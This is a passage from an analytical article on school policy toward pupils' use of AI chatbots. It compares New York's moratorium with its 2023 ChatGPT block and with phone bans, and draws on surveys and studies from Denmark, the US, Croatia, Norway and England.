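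Officials said that using AI to cheat should carry the same consequences as plagiarism, which range from a meeting with parents to suspension. But plagiarism is usually easier to prove, because a teacher can compare the essay with the page it was copied from. A chatbot writes new sentences each time, so there is no original to find. Teachers told Gould that AI use was widespread and hard to prove. Samuels promised clearer "detection mechanisms". If he meant software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, it would be a poor basis for suspending a child, since such programs sometimes flag work that pupils wrote themselves. A teacher can learn more by asking a pupil to explain part of the essay, or by comparing it with one she wrote in class.

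### How many pupils use AI for schoolwork, and for what

The best recent figures on younger pupils come from a survey by Denmark's education ministry. In it, 44 percent of pupils in grades 6 and 8 said they used AI for schoolwork, in class or at home. Of those, 70 percent used it to have something explained, 68 percent to get ideas and 23 percent to get answers without solving the task themselves, according to Jyllands-Posten.

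The last figure is a share of users, so it amounts to about 10 percent of all pupils surveyed. The true share is probably higher, because some children will not admit to copying. Still, most users described uses that can help learning, and a fully effective restriction would stop those too.

Even so, about half of Danish teachers, and 84 percent of those teaching grade 8, feared that some pupils used AI to cheat. This is compatible with the answers above, because two or three pupils copying in a class of 25 would give a teacher good reason to worry. Only 29 percent of school leaders had common guidelines on AI for their whole school, so most Danish pupils could get different rules from different teachers.

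American and Croatian surveys measured different kinds of use. In autumn 2024, the Pew Research Center asked Americans aged 13 to 17 whether they had ever used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Twenty-six percent said they had, twice the share of a year earlier. In its early 2025 survey, CARNET asked about almost daily use of any AI tool for learning.

| Survey | Pupils | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
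| Pew, United States, 2024 | Grades 7 and 8 | Ever used ChatGPT for schoolwork | 20% |
| Pew, United States, 2024 | Grades 9 and 10 | Same | 26% |
| Pew, United States, 2024 | Grades 11 and 12 | Same | 31% |
| CARNET, Croatia, 2025 | Primary | Uses AI for learning almost daily | About 26% |
| CARNET, Croatia, 2025 | Secondary | Same | 40% to 50% |
| Danish ministry, 2026 | Grades 6 and 8 | Uses AI for schoolwork | 44% |

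The table can't be used to rank the three countries, because the questions and years differ and CARNET surveyed only schools in its own project. But AI use rises with age in both surveys that split pupils by age or school stage, and it was already common at 13. The American figures are two years old and certainly too low for today. None of the surveys separates use at home from use at school. The Norwegian figures have the same weakness, because school leaders reported whether their pupils used AI and could hardly know what pupils did in the evening.

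There is much less information on children under 11. In Denmark, 20 percent of fourth-grade teachers said they used generative AI with their pupils in lessons, so some ten-year-olds use AI at school. The American maths records showed no sign of AI shortcuts in grade 5, which suggests that many younger children have not yet formed the habit. A school restriction probably has its largest effect on total use at this age, because children who use chatbots only at school would lose their only access to them.

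### Why New York's 2023 block lasted only months

New York has tried to keep AI out of its schools before. In January 2023, the city blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, about five weeks after its release. Officials worried about pupils' learning and about whether the chatbot's answers were safe and accurate. Los Angeles had done the same in December 2022, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed.

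By May, David Banks, then the schools chancellor, was ready to "embrace" the technology, as Mills Rodrigo recounts. Banks wrote that the early fear had overlooked what AI could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand it in their working lives. The block also did little about homework, its most obvious target, because pupils could open ChatGPT on their own phones outside school, or inside it if they didn't use the school's network.

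The reversal shows that officials can quickly abandon such a policy when they adopted it in a hurry and few people outside the administration are defending it. It is not evidence that the block harmed anyone or failed to protect learning in class, because nobody measured either.

New York's 2026 moratorium has many defenders. Parents organised for months, and a majority of the City Council asked for a pause before Mamdani announced one. A chancellor who wanted to drop the moratorium now would have to argue with them in public. The reasons for restricting AI have also changed since 2023, when officials were responding to a new website that could write essays. Mamdani and Samuels made a broader case about how young children learn, which still applies as models become more accurate.

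The present rule also leaves high schools some room to use AI, so it avoids part of Banks's objection about preparing pupils for work. But New York's technical task is harder than in 2023, when it only had to block one address. It now has to search through dozens of programs and keep checking them.

The moratorium also expires after a year, so the city could return to a permissive policy in 2027 without formally reversing it. That will depend partly on whether parents who saw little change still think the rule is worth defending.

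### What restrictions on phones changed

Both Mamdani and Samuels compared the moratorium with New York State's phone ban. Education Week (2026) reported in May that at least 38 American states restrict phones in schools. In the same article, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said hallways and lunchrooms were full of chatter again. Her union also wants elementary schools to ban student-facing AI. Teachers' impressions are useful, but two European studies tested the effects of phone restrictions more carefully.

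In *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (2024), the economist Sara Abrahamsson studied Norwegian lower secondary schools that had restricted phones on their own initiative, before the national measure of 2024. She asked more than 400 schools when they had introduced their rules and linked the answers to official records of pupils' marks and health care. Because the schools acted in different years, she could use an event study, comparing how pupils' results changed after a ban with results in schools that had not yet introduced one.

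After the bans, girls made about 60 percent fewer visits to specialists for psychological problems. Bullying fell by more than 40 percent among both girls and boys. Girls' average marks rose by 0.08 standard deviations. Their results in externally marked maths exams rose by 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the median effect of an education programme. Boys' marks did not clearly change. The gains were larger for girls from poorer families, and marks improved most in schools with strict rules, such as those that collected phones before lessons.

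These effects are large for such a cheap measure, which is a reason for caution. Schools chose when to ban phones, and a head who did so may also have tackled bullying in other ways that year. Abrahamsson could check that banning and non-banning schools had followed similar trends beforehand, but she could not rule out the effects of other changes made alongside the ban.

*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Goodyear and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit in England. The study compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 20 schools that restricted phones and 10 that allowed them at some times. The two groups' average wellbeing differed by about half a point on a scale from 14 to 70, which could easily be due to chance.

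Pupils in the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, and about half an hour less on social media. But Goodyear and colleagues found no clear difference in total phone use over a whole weekday or at weekends. Either pupils made up the time later or the reduction was too small to detect among several hours of daily use.

The English study looked at a single point in time, so schools with more troubled pupils might have been more likely to adopt strict rules, which would hide a benefit. The Norwegian study followed schools through the change, so it is better evidence about effects. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and a pupil can be bullied less or do better in maths without scoring higher on a wellbeing questionnaire.

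The English result on phone use may be the most useful one for AI. A school rule reduced pupils' phone use at school but had no clear effect on their total use. If AI use follows the same pattern, New York's moratorium will mainly change what pupils do at school.

How much pupils' use of phones and AI outside school matters depends on where the harm occurs. A phone in class distracts its owner and the pupils nearby, and a good deal of bullying needs an audience of classmates, so a ban during school hours removes much of the problem even if pupils go back online afterwards. The main worry about AI is that it does pupils' work for them, which can happen just as easily at home. AI is also harder for teachers to control than phones, which they can see and collect, because a software company can add an AI feature overnight to a program the class is supposed to use.

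Erin Mote, who heads the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, told K-12 Dive that many worries about AI in schools came from confusing personal phones, consumer products and classroom technology. The studies partly support her. A phone ban removes games and messages, which few teachers used in lessons, whereas an AI ban can remove a maths tutor that a teacher chose. The phone studies show that schools can enforce a rule during the day, but because of this difference they are weak evidence that removing AI would raise marks.

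### What a school can achieve if pupils use AI at home

Even if pupils use chatbots at home, a restriction at school still gives them time to work without one. If a seventh-grader writes one essay a month at home with a chatbot and one a month in class without it, she gets half the practice she would get from writing both herself, which is much better than none. Her teacher can also see from the class essay what she can do alone. Without any unaided work, the teacher may not notice that a pupil with excellent homework cannot build an argument.

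Schools can increase this effect by moving the important practice into lessons and giving homework less weight in marks. For example, pupils could read the chapter at home and write about it in class. A teacher who supervises 40 minutes of writing has to leave something else out, but the approach works whether or not the city can detect AI, and it spares honest pupils from competing with classmates who hand in a chatbot's essay.

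A restriction also stops the school from introducing a child to AI before her parents have decided whether they want her to use it, and it keeps her schoolwork out of some companies' systems. Neither benefit depends on test scores, but both are smaller for a 13-year-old who already has chatbots on her phone.

The effect on inequality could go either way. Brizard and Buery feared that a ban would leave poor children without AI or without guidance on it. Basic access now seems a smaller problem than they suggested, because most teenagers can easily use free chatbots. In a Pew survey from the autumn of 2025, 62 percent of American teenagers in households earning more than $75,000 a year used ChatGPT, compared with 52 percent in poorer households. There was a gap, but most teenagers in the poorer group had access.

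Pupils may differ more in the help they get from adults. One parent might sit beside her son, ask the chatbot for a hint and make him finish the problem. Another might work evenings and never have used a chatbot, while her son copies the answer. The ban does not cause this difference, but the school gives up a chance to reduce it by showing both boys how to ask for a hint. Lessons about AI could make up for some of this without either boy using a chatbot at school, but New York has planned none below ninth grade.

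However, giving every pupil the same tool does not ensure equal benefits. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained most from Gemini, and in Tennessee the typical pupil barely used the tutor. If keen pupils get more out of AI, a school that gives it to everyone may widen the gap between them and the rest. Abrahamsson's result also shows that a phone restriction can help poorer children most, perhaps because their families find it harder to set limits at home.

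Discipline could be unequal as well. Pupils whose parents know the rules can contest an accusation of cheating by bringing earlier drafts and asking for evidence, while those whose parents do not speak English well may accept the punishment. New York could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence than an AI detector's score before it suspends anyone.

### Whether voluntary courses reach the pupils who need them

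Croatia's courses, unlike a blocked school website, can change what pupils do at home, but they reach only about 2 percent of pupils in the grades they cover. In a group of 1,000 pupils like those in the Danish survey, about 100 would use AI to get answers without solving the task. If 20 randomly chosen pupils from the group took a course, about two of them would be among those 100, so even a course that stopped every participant from doing this would leave about 98 pupils who still did.

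The real number is probably lower, because the schools that take part are likely to be those where a teacher was already interested in AI. Many of their pupils might have heard something sensible about chatbots anyway. Schools that are short of computer science teachers, or whose head is tired of new projects, are less likely to join, and their pupils may have nobody else to ask.

CARNET could check this quite easily by comparing participating schools with the rest on size, location, test results and parents' education. If the courses are concentrated in well-staffed city schools, CARNET could offer other schools a visiting teacher or an online class. Fixed payment for the extra hours would probably help too, because the courses would depend less on teachers' goodwill, which varies between schools.

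Norway's advice may have a similar weakness. Municipalities that already distrusted AI in primary schools can follow it without changing anything, while those that have invested in a tool have the most reason to rely on the word "mainly". Advice and optional courses tend to attract people who already agree with them, so the number of schools that follow a policy can be much larger than the number that changed because of it.

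Compulsory lessons can reach every pupil, but schools then have to rely on reluctant teachers and have less time. New York's two modules will reach every high-school pupil, including those who copy their homework, if schools deliver them, but they last 90 minutes in total. Croatian pupils who volunteer for a course can have 35 hours a year. A short compulsory unit, with the longer course for pupils who want more, would reach those who copy their homework without requiring thousands of specialist teachers.
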